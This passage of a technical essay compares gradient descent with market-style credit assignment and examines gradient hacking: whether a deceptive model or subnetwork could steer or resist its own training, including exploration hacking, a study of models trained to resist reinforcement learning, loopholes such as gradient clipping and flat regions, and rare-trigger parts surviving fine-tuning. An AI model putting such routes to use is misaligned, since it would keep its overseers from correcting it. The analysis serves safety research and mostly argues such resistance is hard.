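| A part can gain credit without improving the whole | No, for small steps and the loss on the current examples | A wrong training target, or a batch that happens to be unrepresentative | A wrong target misleads the whole network, and the errors of random batches tend to cancel |
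| A part can influence its own credit | Yes | A unit's activity, which enters into the derivatives for its outgoing weights | The influence works through the calculation of the loss, and a unit can't edit the result |
| Credit buys survival, influence or copies | Partly: it buys influence | A larger weight, which also speeds up learning in the weights it connects to | The procedure doesn't copy or delete parts, and a growing weight grows only while that lowers the loss |
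| New variants keep arriving | No | Random starting weights, as a supply of variants delivered once | Training reshapes the existing parts instead of replacing them |
| Credit lasts | No, although its effect on the weights does | Momentum and other records kept by the optimiser | The records fade, and one weight can't pass its record to another |

The second row matters most, because that condition has the best experimental support, but its answer also carries the most qualifications.

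#### Weights as wealth

Weight size is an imperfect analogue of wealth, though it is the most tempting one, since a large weight and a rich rule both have more influence on what the system does. In the two-layer chain, changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.4 doubles the first weight but leaves the output unchanged. The extra size doesn't help the first weight grow, either. Its derivative depends on the second weight, which is now half as large, so the derivative's magnitude falls from 0.48 to 0.24.

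Schmidhuber made weights behave like money in the neural bucket brigade. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, he required credit to be conserved, so one part could gain credit only if another lost it. Gradient descent has no such requirement, so the weights in a network can all grow or all shrink at the same time.

Weight decay brings the analogy closer. The market in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* can charge its current owner a small rent, which multiplies the owner's wealth by $1 - \varepsilon$ at each step. Weight decay does the same sum for every weight, whether or not the network used it for the current example. If the decay pulls a weight towards zero with a force of $c\,w$, the weight stops changing when the gradient pushes back equally hard:

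$$w = \frac{1}{c}\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)$$

This has the same form as Balduzzi's $w = \eta m$ and as a rule's strength under the bucket brigade. In each case, a part settles at a size proportional to its credit, but credit is defined differently. A rule's credit is the payment it happens to receive, and the credit of Balduzzi's connection is the reward that follows a joint spike. Here, a weight's credit is how much slightly increasing it would reduce the network's loss, so a useless weight shrinks toward zero.

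A Hayek program that pays a little tax acts the same way as before, provided it can still afford its next bid. Taxing a useful weight by shrinking it immediately changes what the network computes. This creates a small error, which produces a gradient that pushes the weight back toward its previous size.

#### Momentum as savings

Momentum keeps a running total of each weight's derivatives. At each step, the optimiser might multiply the total by 0.9, add the newest derivative and move the weight by an amount proportional to the result. The total is something like savings from earlier successes.

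The savings can briefly protect a part that has become harmful. Suppose a weight's derivative has been −1 for a long time, so raising the weight reduced the loss. The running total is then about −10. Now the data change and the derivative becomes +0.5, so raising the weight increases the loss. The old total takes time to decay, and the weight keeps rising for another ten steps before it starts to fall.

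In Grefenstette's game, R6's winnings sustained the losing move, R4, indefinitely. Momentum can't sustain part of a network this way, because each weight has its own momentum and can't use another's. Momentum also decays within a few dozen steps unless new derivatives renew it. Adam also tracks the size of recent derivatives, but this record works more like a progressive tax than like savings, since it shrinks the steps of weights with large derivatives.

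Balduzzi's account of backpropagation as a game separates the signals that players receive from the method they use to act on them. Momentum adds this memory only to the method. Backpropagation still sends each part the correct derivative for the current weights, and the optimiser mixes it with older derivatives.

#### One supply of variants

Random starting weights give a network many varied units. Some happen to respond to something useful, and training strengthens those. This looks like selection from an initial population, except that no new units are added later. A Hayek machine, by contrast, kept creating mutated programs throughout its run, so a mutation could by chance exploit a weakness that had only just appeared.

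New things can still arise in a network after the first step, because gradient descent can turn a unit into something quite unlike its starting state. It does this through small changes, each of which follows the slope of the loss, apart from some noise from the random choice of examples. A mutation in a Hayek machine doesn't have to follow any such slope, and the market tests the new program only after it has entered.

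#### Influence over credit

Gradient descent most clearly meets the condition that parts can influence their own credit. In the two-layer chain, the derivative for the second weight is $\lambda_2 z_1$, so the second weight stops changing when the first layer outputs zero.

A single unit can likewise go without updates from certain examples. If it outputs zero for them and its activation function is flat at that point, none of its weights get a gradient. It also adds nothing to the network's output on those examples, whereas Holland's parasite had to be active to collect its share.

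## Could a subnetwork protect itself from gradient descent? Arguments and toy models

A silent unit escapes updates only because it has no influence on the network's output. To protect itself in a way that matters, a subnetwork would have to keep influencing that output while blocking or steering the changes training makes to its weights.

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, proposed something close to this in *Gradient hacking* (2019), which concerns a whole model that has its own goal and hides it. In his example, the trainers have expensive tools that can detect deceptive reasoning, so they plan to run them only once, after training. A model that knew this might influence its training so that it ends up behaving the same way with no deceptive reasoning left to find.

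The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. With a fixed set of training data, the landscape is fixed too, and it covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings at which the network resists change. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, therefore considers it confused to picture an agent inside the network reshaping the landscape, as people often do. The question is whether training can reach a setting at which the network resists change and stay there.

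### A threat to fail

Hubinger suggested that a model could check whether its goal had changed and fail badly if it had. Changing the goal in any way while holding the other weights fixed would then raise the loss. He thought gradient descent would therefore not change the goal, so the model would never actually fail in this way.

But a threat to fail past some threshold doesn't change the derivative before that threshold. Let $x$ measure how far the goal has drifted, and suppose the loss falls by 0.1 per unit of $x$ until $x$ passes 1, where the model fails. At $x = 0.9$ the derivative is still −0.1, so training keeps raising $x$ until the model fails. Richard Ngo, in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), expects training to cross the threshold, bounce back and cross again until something else changes. Once the model is failing, training also pushes against whatever makes it fail.

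Moving the threshold up to the current value doesn't help. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) points out that if a tiny increase in a weight raises a smooth loss, a tiny decrease must lower it by about the same amount. The only way to hold a weight still is to make its derivative zero. According to the same post, Hubinger said in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed the example.

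A gradual threat does better. Ngo also considers a model that fails a little more the further its goal drifts, and he expects the drift to stop where the cost of failing balances the benefit of drifting. A toy loss shows what happens next:

$$L = -0.1\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,x^2$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the guard, meaning how steeply the failure grows. The drift settles at $x = 0.1/k$, so a guard of strength 1 holds it at 0.1. But $k$ is also a weight, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $k$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which is positive whenever the goal has drifted. Training therefore weakens the guard, which lets the goal drift further, which in turn weakens the guard faster. With a learning rate of 0.01, a guard of strength 1 lasts about 7,000 steps.

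A guard of strength 10 lasts about a thousand times as long. It holds the drift so close to zero that the model hardly ever fails, so training does little to remove it. Weight decay would help a lot by shrinking the guard. The 0.2% per update that Rumelhart and colleagues used would reduce $k$ from 10 to 1 in about 1,150 steps.

The toy loss also shows how hard it is for such a guard to arise. The derivative for $k$ is never negative, so strengthening the guard never reduces this loss by itself. Training could still build a guard if strengthening it also helped with something else. At strength 10 the derivative is only 0.00005, so a small side benefit would outweigh it. The guard would then survive, and remain vulnerable, for the same reasons as the unit that priced farmhouses better and bungalows worse.

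Hubinger replied to Ngo that he was mostly worried about a deceptive model that already has a nearly perfect loss. In the toy loss, this means replacing the 0.1 with zero. Nothing then pushes the goal in any direction, so a gradual guard only has to resist random drift and training's general bias toward some solutions. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because real tasks are too complex for perfect scores and trainers can always set harder ones.

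He also described how resistance could last even when it hurts performance. Many slightly different versions of an intelligent and determined model might all conclude that they should resist, so changing a few weights wouldn't change the decision. This argument is reasonable for a whole model with broad knowledge, but much weaker for a small subnetwork, which would need that knowledge too.

### Hacking credit without touching the gradient

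In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Ngo uses "credit hacking" as a broader term than "gradient hacking". A model credit hacks when it influences its training for a while by using knowledge about that training that the training algorithm doesn't use. Ngo includes effects that may eventually disappear, because they might last until the model is deployed or is capable enough to misbehave in other ways.

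The clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. If a model predicts that an action would earn a high reward but avoids it, training can't reinforce that action until the model takes it by chance. Ngo calls this exploration hacking. Backpropagation doesn't prevent it, because the derivatives can only credit actions that the model tried.

There is now some experimental evidence that models can resist training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to underperform selectively and found that they could then resist reinforcement learning. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned openly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. The researchers deliberately trained the first group to resist, so those results don't show that resistance would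 arise unprompted. Both cases also involve the whole model holding back, whereas the parasites in classifier systems prospered at the expense of other parts of the system.

Ngo worries that his definition of credit hacking is too broad. It would include a model that has learned to be obedient and so never tries to seize a datacenter to get a high reward. That seems like an ordinary case of a model acting on a learned goal.

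### Why gradient descent is hard to exploit

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the fullest argument that a subnetwork could not protect itself. It describes a harmful subnetwork that makes another part of the network produce wrong outputs. Training would simultaneously change the subnetwork's internal workings, the inputs it relies on, its connections to the other part, and the other part's sensitivity to it and effect on the output. The argument rests on five properties of gradient descent.

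**Training updates every connected weight at once, by its own effect on the loss.** This is the strongest of the five arguments, and it follows directly from how backpropagation works. But Conjecture goes slightly too far in inferring that a connected subnetwork can't shield any part of itself. A weight's derivative depends on the weights after it, so a part with little influence on the output also gets little correction. For example, if a path made of two equal weights raises the loss in proportion to their product, both weights shrink by a fixed percentage per step, and the path fades gradually. A part that raises the loss can therefore last longer if it has little influence on the output, but it can't keep a large influence for long.

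**Each update goes in the direction of steepest descent.** Conjecture concludes from this that there is no slack to exploit. That is right for small steps, although the direction depends on the optimiser, since Adam and plain gradient descent move in different directions given the same derivatives. But Conjecture also says that training leaves no room for a trade between a part's good and bad effects because it adds them up, and the farmhouse unit is a counterexample to that claim.

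**Gradient descent is stateless.** A part can't earn credit now and spend it later. This is true of the plain method, but most large networks train with optimisers that have a memory. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, work out what the memory does. They replace each past setting of the weights with an estimate based on the current one, and add a correction. For momentum with learning rate $h$ and a memory that keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the running total at each step, the result is close to plain gradient descent, with learning rate $h/(1-\beta)$, on a different loss:

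$$\tilde L = L + \frac{h\,\beta}{2\,(1-\beta)^2}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

The extra term penalises places where the loss is steep. Its coefficient is 0.45 when $h = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so a gradient of length 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.0045. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a memoryless rule can match momentum to any desired precision.

This mostly supports Conjecture. If a rule that uses only the current weights gives nearly the same results, no part of the network can survive for long just because it was useful earlier. It also qualifies the claim that every step is aimed at lowering the loss, because momentum slightly favours anything that makes the loss landscape flatter. The effect depends on the optimiser. Cattaneo and Shigida find that the memory in AdamW, which is common for large language models, has an "anti-regularization" effect instead.

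Gradient descent uses only first derivatives and measures only infinitesimal changes. For both reasons, a subnetwork can't protect itself by making the network fail disastrously if training changes it, because the derivatives don't register that failure. Training triggers the failure and then removes its cause. This fits the threshold example above, though the network performs terribly in the meantime.

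Conjecture recommends methods that use second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes, because they would clear out subnetworks hiding in nearly flat regions. This fits badly with the previous point, because some threats do affect such methods. In the toy loss, the second derivative with respect to $x$ is $k$, so the guard would directly affect the size of their steps.

### The exceptions Conjecture concedes

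Conjecture describes gradient hacking as probably impossible under ideal gradient descent and lists four ways in which practice departs from the ideal.

Trainers usually clip gradients, shrinking any gradient above a set size. A subnetwork with enormous weights might then change very slowly. If clipping limits a weight's change to 0.001 per step, a weight of 1,000 needs a million steps to reach zero. This would be easy to notice because the same weights would keep hitting the limit.

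Training also averages the gradient over a batch of examples, so a part might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, leaving its own weights unchanged. Conjecture considers this the hardest exception to detect. But it is harder to exploit than it sounds, because in most networks the calculation for one example doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so a part can't adjust its behaviour to offset the other examples. Its good and bad effects have to balance over the training data as a whole, which again makes it a farmhouse unit.

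The third exception is regions where gradient descent moves very slowly, for example because the loss is almost flat. A part could last there for an entire training run. The fourth is any point in the network where the designers block gradients or where the derivative doesn't exist. Designers know where those points are, so they know where to look for a protected part.

All of this applies only to training on data that the model can't influence. In reinforcement learning, a model can also steer its training through its actions, which help determine what it trains on next. Ngo mentions that a model might also leave itself messages that persist between episodes, so that later versions become more likely to resist.

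Conjecture contrasts gradient descent with methods, such as genetic algorithms, that accept any change that lowers the loss, even if it isn't the best small change. It predicts that gradient hackers would show up much more clearly under these methods. The evidence from classifier systems fits that prediction only loosely, since Grefenstette's losing move, R4, did well without any breeding.

### Attempts to build one

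Conjecture based its view partly on its failed attempts to construct small examples by hand, and it acknowledges that these failures could reflect a lack of creativity. Other people have also tried to construct examples.

A commenter on Hubinger's post described trying to make a network that always misread one handwritten digit as another and had no gradient on examples of either, so that further training on correct labels would leave the error in place. Further training corrected the error anyway, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to make the experiment work.

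In 2021 a group on EleutherAI's chat server tried to design a network with an honest subnetwork, a malicious subnetwork and a mechanism that spoiled the honest one's output unless the malicious one did well at its own task. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) reports that they found neither a working example nor a proof that none exists. The malicious subnetwork could learn only if gradients flowed through the spoiling mechanism, but those gradients would also dismantle the mechanism.

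Readers of that post argued over whether a backup copy could help. If either of two copies is enough to cause a failure, changing one alone makes no difference, so each might have a derivative of zero. But gradient descent changes both copies together. For a smooth function, the effect of a small joint change is the sum of the separate effects, so if both effects are always zero when the copies agree, the pair can't affect the output. This objection holds when the copies are combined smoothly, but it doesn't rule out a failure so complete that weakening both copies slightly makes no difference, which is another flat region. Ngo pointed out in a similar exchange that if both copies respond to the same internal signal, training can change the signal.

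*Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker* (2023) defines a gradient hacker as a network that receives its own weights as an input, settles at a point that isn't the best available, returns to it after any small disturbance, and contains units that calculate the gradient. One reader proposed a network with an ordinary local minimum and a separate gradient calculator that had no effect on the output. The calculator's weights could then drift freely, so the network wouldn't return to the same point. Another suggested a network with every weight at zero, which stays put only until something disturbs it. The first proposal also shows a weakness in the definition, which a network could satisfy by calculating its gradient while being stuck for unrelated reasons.

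Failures by a few people working by hand are weak evidence. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) makes a better argument from research on tamper resistance, which tries to make a model's safety training hard to undo. Researchers in that field can optimise every weight directly for resistance to later training, yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning consistently undid the resistance produced by a leading method. A model that has to resist through its own calculations has fewer options than those researchers do.

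The post acknowledges that tamper-resistance methods may be immature, and that researchers mostly apply them after the main training, whereas a goal-pursuing part might form earlier. One reader raised the separate problem that a part that responds only to a rare trigger may survive further training because nothing in the new data activates it. Like the silent unit, that part survives because it receives no gradient, not because it manipulates one, and it can still act later if the trigger appears.

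Designers outside a network can easily protect part of it from updates. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) blocks some updates to one part of a model, so that a separate, removable part learns from detected cases of cheating on a task. The paper suggests that the removable part may also reduce how much the rest of the model learns from undetected cheating. One of the three possible explanations it offers is that further examples of a behaviour produce smaller updates if the model already makes that behaviour likely. This would resemble the case of the two paths that shared one error.

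### Patterns that reinforce themselves

Nothing so far explains how a self-protecting part would first arise. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* offers an explanation that doesn't require the part to have any information about its training.

Wentworth imagines a ball rolling down a landscape with many dimensions. Small bumps deflect it, and where two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows whichever deflects it more. If the bumps that deflect the ball most also lead it to places where similar bumps are taller, the deflection gets stronger. Eventually the ball is rolling slowly along a walled path, with much lower ground just outside. He calls such self-reinforcing patterns "demons".

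His examples come from outside machine learning. In chemistry, some early molecules changed which reactions happened easily, and so produced more of themselves. In companies, managers may choose actions that look good over actions that make money. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which widens the gap between looking good and making money.

Readers asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, a dip where the ball gets stuck. Wentworth answered that the difference is competition. The ball can follow only one of several bumps, so selection favors the ones that steer it best. He thought this required a landscape in which bumps that steer the ball now tend to keep steering it later, but he didn't know how to state that requirement precisely. The essay gives no mathematical account of when demons appear.

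A simulation from February 2020, called Tessellating Hills, put the idea to a simple test. It contains no neural network, only a loss with one main coordinate and 16 side coordinates:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \cdot \text{splotch}_j(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term rewards steady progress in $x_0$. Each splotch is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random waves, and $x_j$ sets the strength of pattern $j$. With $\epsilon = 0.0025$, the hills are very faint near the start. If a pattern happens to have ridges that deflect the search towards larger $x_j$, the pattern becomes stronger and deflects the search more. At the settings used, a single side coordinate must reach about 130 before its hills are typically as steep as the main slope.

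The search started with every coordinate at zero and took 5,000 steps of fixed length, with some random noise added. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew quickly. Progress slowed after about 3,500 steps, and from about 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

So a local search can build its own trap, but it is much less clear that competition between patterns caused this one. A commenter reran the simulation with a single side coordinate, which leaves no other pattern to compete with, and the search still got stuck. The simulation's author replied that some random settings didn't produce this behaviour, which seemed to mean that selection could still play a role. But in the setting he named, the ridges happened to run exactly at right angles to the main direction, and even that run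 slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The commenter's simpler explanation was that the search gets stuck on the first slanted ridge it meets.

The author agreed that the model was contrived and said it revealed little about how common demons are. He had built in the feedback by multiplying each pattern by the coordinate it might push. Multiplication also occurs in neural networks, and it is what kept the stronger of two equally useful paths ahead. It is doubtful whether anything in a real network keeps deflecting training towards a larger version of itself while better directions remain open. Ngo thinks true local minima are rare in networks because there are so many directions to escape in.

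Even a demon of this sort would have no goal. A pattern of hills doesn't represent an outcome, and the pattern in the simulation had no other way to grow if the first was blocked. Trainers can also rerun training from an earlier saved copy, as one of Wentworth's readers pointed out, whereas evolution and companies can't be rerun this way.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Biologists have documented parts of organisms that gain at the expense of the whole. In most animals and plants, each of the two variants of a gene has a 50% chance of being in a given egg or sperm. But in mice, a variant called the *t* haplotype damages sperm that don't carry it, so more than half of the offspring inherit it. Biologists call this meiotic drive. In 2025 an evolutionary biologist compared it with gradient hacking, suggesting that some circuits in a network might likewise survive just because they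 resist being rewritten.

A short calculation shows how much harm drive can support. Suppose a rare variant gets into a fraction $d$ of its carriers' offspring instead of half, and carriers have a fraction $s$ fewer offspring. Its share of the population multiplies each generation by

$$2\,d\,(1-s)$$

With $d = 0.9$, the variant spreads as long as it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than about 44%. This is a very clear case of internal rent-seeking, and it requires no foresight. It works because a gene's success depends on both the organism's success and the random draw that decides which variant each offspring inherits, and the gene can bias that draw.

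Gradient descent has no such lottery, so a weight that raises the loss can't compensate by getting into more networks. From this comparison, we would expect resistant circuits to be more common where something shields part of a network from updates, which agrees with Conjecture's list of exceptions.

The comparison with genes is more useful for understanding how units could persist as a group. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, which favours variants that do well in many combinations. The *t* haplotype is an exception because its genes sit on a stretch of chromosome that doesn't get reshuffled. Gradient descent doesn't reshuffle anything either. It adjusts each weight given the current values of the others, so a unit that adds 0.5 to every estimate and another that subtracts 0.5 can both persist indefinitely, even though the network would do just as well without the pair.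 Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, is the nearest thing to reshuffling. It would often switch off only one of the two, and the resulting error would push both towards zero.

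## Experiments on competition and payment inside neural networks

Many of the largest language models contain subnetworks that compete to be used. These subnetworks don't pay one another, and they all train on the whole network's loss, so they show what competition alone does under gradient descent. In other experiments, researchers made networks more like classifier systems by adding payments between parts, scores from a learned judge, or copying of successful learners.

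### Experts that never get a turn

A mixture-of-experts layer consists of a router and a set of subnetworks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the few highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed that the router tends to end up favouring the same few experts whatever the input. The imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the router then chooses them even more often.

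"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" tested the effect of uneven load in a language model with 256 experts, four of which were active at a time. With nothing to balance the load, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of all inputs. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 when the load was kept even. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so most of the 256 experts in the unbalanced model were apparently adding very little. Its load was about as uneven as if 25 experts had shared all the work equally, which suggests the same thing.

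*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) works out how gradients update the router and the experts. An expert that the router doesn't choose has no effect on the output for that token, so neither the expert's weights nor the router's weights for that expert get a gradient from the prediction error. If the router does choose an expert, training raises the expert's score for similar tokens when using it more would lower the loss, and reduces the score when using it more would raise the loss.

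In versions where the weights on the chosen experts add up to 1, the push on expert $i$'s score is

$$p_i\,(h_i - \bar h)$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight on the expert's output, $h_i$ is how fast the loss would fall if only that weight grew, and $\bar h$ is the weighted average of $h$ over the chosen experts. Suppose the router chooses two experts with equal weight and $h$ values of 0.2 and 0.1. The first gets a push of 0.025 and the second gets −0.025. A third expert with a value of 0.4 gets no push if the router didn't choose it. By contrast, the weaker path in the two-path example still grew in proportion to its size.

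The collapse hurts the network because some experts never learn anything, but the favoured experts aren't parasites. Removing the busiest one would presumably make the model much worse, since more than a quarter of the inputs go through it. A favoured expert also couldn't keep doing harm for long. If the first expert's value dropped to −0.2, the push on its score would be −0.075, and gradient descent would also be repairing its weights. However, the push depends only on a comparison among the chosen experts. If both do equally badly, neither score changes, and a better idle expert still doesn't get a turn.

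### Subsidies for idle experts

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores and a penalty for uneven use of experts to the loss. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that without such measures, routers still usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of experts. It also notes that a weak penalty has too little effect, while a strong one can make the model worse at its main task. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. The router's weights for different experts were nearly three times as similar in the model that used a penalty as in the other, because the penalty sends a gradient from every token to every expert's router weights.

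That alternative comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). The router adds a number, called a bias, to each expert's score when deciding which experts to run. After every batch, the bias rises by a small step if the expert received less than its share of tokens and falls by the same step if it received more. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters performed better and had a more even load with this method than with the penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this method with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a sequence. Experts don't compete in the model's first few layers, where a fixed formula assigns tokens to them.

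*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) shows that the biases act as multipliers, or prices, for the requirement that every expert carry an equal load. Unlike the prices in backpropagation, the biases carry over from one batch to the next, and backpropagation treats them as constants.

A bias is therefore a form of stored credit that an expert doesn't have to earn. With the usual step of 0.001, the bias of an expert that gets no tokens rises by 0.1 in 100 batches, even if the expert is useless. But in Ahrac and colleagues' models, the bias affects only which experts run, not how much weight their outputs get. An expert that runs also gets gradients that make it more useful.

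Biases can also grow too large. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes trying this method in a model that ran only one of 96 experts for each token. In the lower layers, the biases kept growing until they outweighed the router's scores, and the load became much less even. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes routing that can become unstable late in training. Using full-sized bias steps early on and then gradually reducing them to zero made routing significantly more stable.

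Uneven use of experts isn't always a fault. An expert may be used often because it is good at something that comes up often. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may need uneven specialisation, even though the hardware runs best with an even load.

### One feature uses up the error

Parts of a network can also compete without a router, because they reduce the same error. This competition does more damage if the losing part would have been useful later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where the most frequent features in the data slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for networks that classify inputs.

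Such networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the strength of an example's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. At a margin of zero, the pull is 0.5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 4.6, the pull is only 0.01, so every other feature in that example learns from it fifty times more slowly. For a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the network ends up learning about the weaker one.

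In one experiment, a network had to tell images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. They also mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network that used only shape could get at most 75% right. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights raised this to 68.4%, although the researchers chose the settings using the test data. The penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that the error vanishes, so the shape features keep getting a gradient. The network still learned to use colour. On coloured images with the digits removed, both versions did equally badly.

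Colour was the more reliable cue during training, so relying on it didn't raise the training loss. The harm appeared only when the test reversed the colours, after training had stopped. If colour had become misleading during training, the margins on those examples would have turned negative. At a margin of −4.6 the pull is 0.99, close to its maximum, so training would have corrected the mistake quickly.

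The paper also reports a test on photographs of faces, where the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training classified 94.6% of the test images correctly, but only 40.4% in its worst group. The penalty on outputs raised the worst group's score to 83.2% and lowered the overall score to 91.6%. Starvation therefore accompanied a higher overall score but much lower accuracy on a group too small to affect that score much. The paper notes that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the strong features remain predictive.

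It's also doubtful whether the winning feature here counts as a part of the network. In the theory, a feature is a pattern in how the output responds to all the weights at once, so two competing features can involve the same units.

### A small subnetwork displaces a large one

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied competitors that are easier to separate. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the numbers in three positions. These positions were the same for every input, and the network had to learn which they were. The network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on 1,000 examples. It soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, an effect known as grokking.

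To find out which units mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights first and looked for the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the full network. This set became orders of magnitude smaller at the jump. In the end it contained six units in three runs and eight in the other two. A straightforward solution needs eight units, one for each combination of three inputs, and the researchers also found one that needs six. The units in this final set had about the same average weight size as the others until shortly before the jump. Then their weights grew rapidly while those of the other units slowly decayed.

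Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Their loss is zero once every training example is right by a set margin, and from then on only weight decay changes the weights. As the weights shrink, some examples fall short of the margin again, and the resulting updates are largest for units that help with many examples. A unit that detects one of the eight combinations helps with about 125 of the 1,000 training examples, whereas a unit in the earlier solution may help with only a few. This would explain why the small group took over, but the researchers didn't measure it directly.

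The takeover improved the whole network. It also shows that an established solution can be replaced even though it fits the training data perfectly. In a classifier system, a rule with that record would have accumulated a lot of strength, but the older units had no stored credit to protect them when decay set in. The units that replaced them face the same decay, although Merrill and colleagues didn't test what happens if the new units become harmful.

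### Neural networks that bid against each other

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave each part its own objective. Each bidder has one fixed action and a small neural network that turns the current situation into a bid. The bidders buy and sell control as in a Hayek machine, and reinforcement learning adjusts each one's network to increase its own profit. Bidders have no wealth and don't go bankrupt or produce offspring, so this tests the payment rule more cleanly than the Hayek experiments did.

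If the winner pays its own bid, it has a reason to bid less than the action is worth to it. For example, if an action is worth 0.8 to one bidder and the next-highest bid is 0.6, that bidder profits most by bidding just over 0.6. Chang and colleagues instead used a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder can then safely bid 0.8, because it pays 0.6 whether it bids 0.8 or just over 0.6.

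Charging the winner only the second-highest bid creates money if the seller still receives the highest bid. When all other bids are near zero, a bidder can bid 100 for something worth 1 and pay almost nothing, while the seller collects 100. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues gave every bidder a clone with the same action. A bidder and its clone value every situation equally, so the two highest bids should be the same. They prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs, and that the whole system acts optimally in this equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning will reach it.

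They compared three payment rules on a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end:

| Seller receives | Winner pays | Without clones | With clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | Highest bid (bucket brigade) | Bids fell close to zero | The reward spread back along the row |
| Highest bid | Second-highest bid | The bidder for the wrong direction outbid the right one | The same failure |
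| Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Bids fell close to zero | The reward spread back, and the system learned fastest |

The middle rule probably failed even with clones because each bidder draws its bid at random from a range it has learned. If two clones bid 0.75 and 0.65, the seller receives 0.75 but the buyer pays only 0.65, so the sale creates an extra 0.10. Walking back and forth produces more sales than going straight to the goal, and so more of this extra money. The programs in Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek machine also exploited money that came from outside the system.

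In another test, a bidder profited by trading with itself. From place 1, moving left earns 0.5 and leads to place 0, while moving right runs into a wall and earns 0.3. From place 0, moving right earns 0.5 and leads back to place 1, while moving left leads to permanent penalties. The best plan is to move back and forth between the two places, which earns 0.5 per move.

This plan fails under the third payment rule without clones. The left bidder bids zero at place 0, since moving left there would be a disaster. Zero is the second-highest bid, so the left bidder earns nothing for bringing the system to place 0, and its move from place 1 is worth only the immediate 0.5. The right bidder can stay at place 1, earn 0.3 and sell the place to itself at the left bidder's bid of 0.5, so staying is worth 0.8 to it. It wins every auction and makes a profit of 0.3 each time, while the system earns 0.3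 per move instead of 0.5. These figures ignore discounting of later rewards. When Chang and colleagues added clones, a second right bidder competed for place 0, the left bidder was paid for bringing the system there, and the system learned to do better.

This is rent-seeking inside a neural network, and it resembles the case of R4. The right bidder gains credit at place 1 by harming the whole system, and it loses this advantage when a clone changes the payments but not the task. Gradient-based learning trained every bidder in this system, so gradient descent alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The shared loss is therefore the main protection against it for the parts of an ordinary network.

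The experiment is still little evidence for goal-pursuing subnetworks. Each bidder had just 16 hidden units, which turned a situation into a range of bids, and the designers trained it to increase its own profit.

With clones and the third payment rule, the design also worked on harder tasks. In one, bidders chose rotations and shifts to make distorted images of digits recognisable to a fixed network, and the average reward was 0.933 out of 1. In another, they chose among ready-made skills for moving between two rooms. When the researchers switched the reward to a different target, the bidders adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills, and fewer of their weights changed.

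### Several objectives in one program

The shared loss can also disappear by accident. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, study learners that each follow the gradient of their own profit. In one example, two learners control one number each, and their profits are

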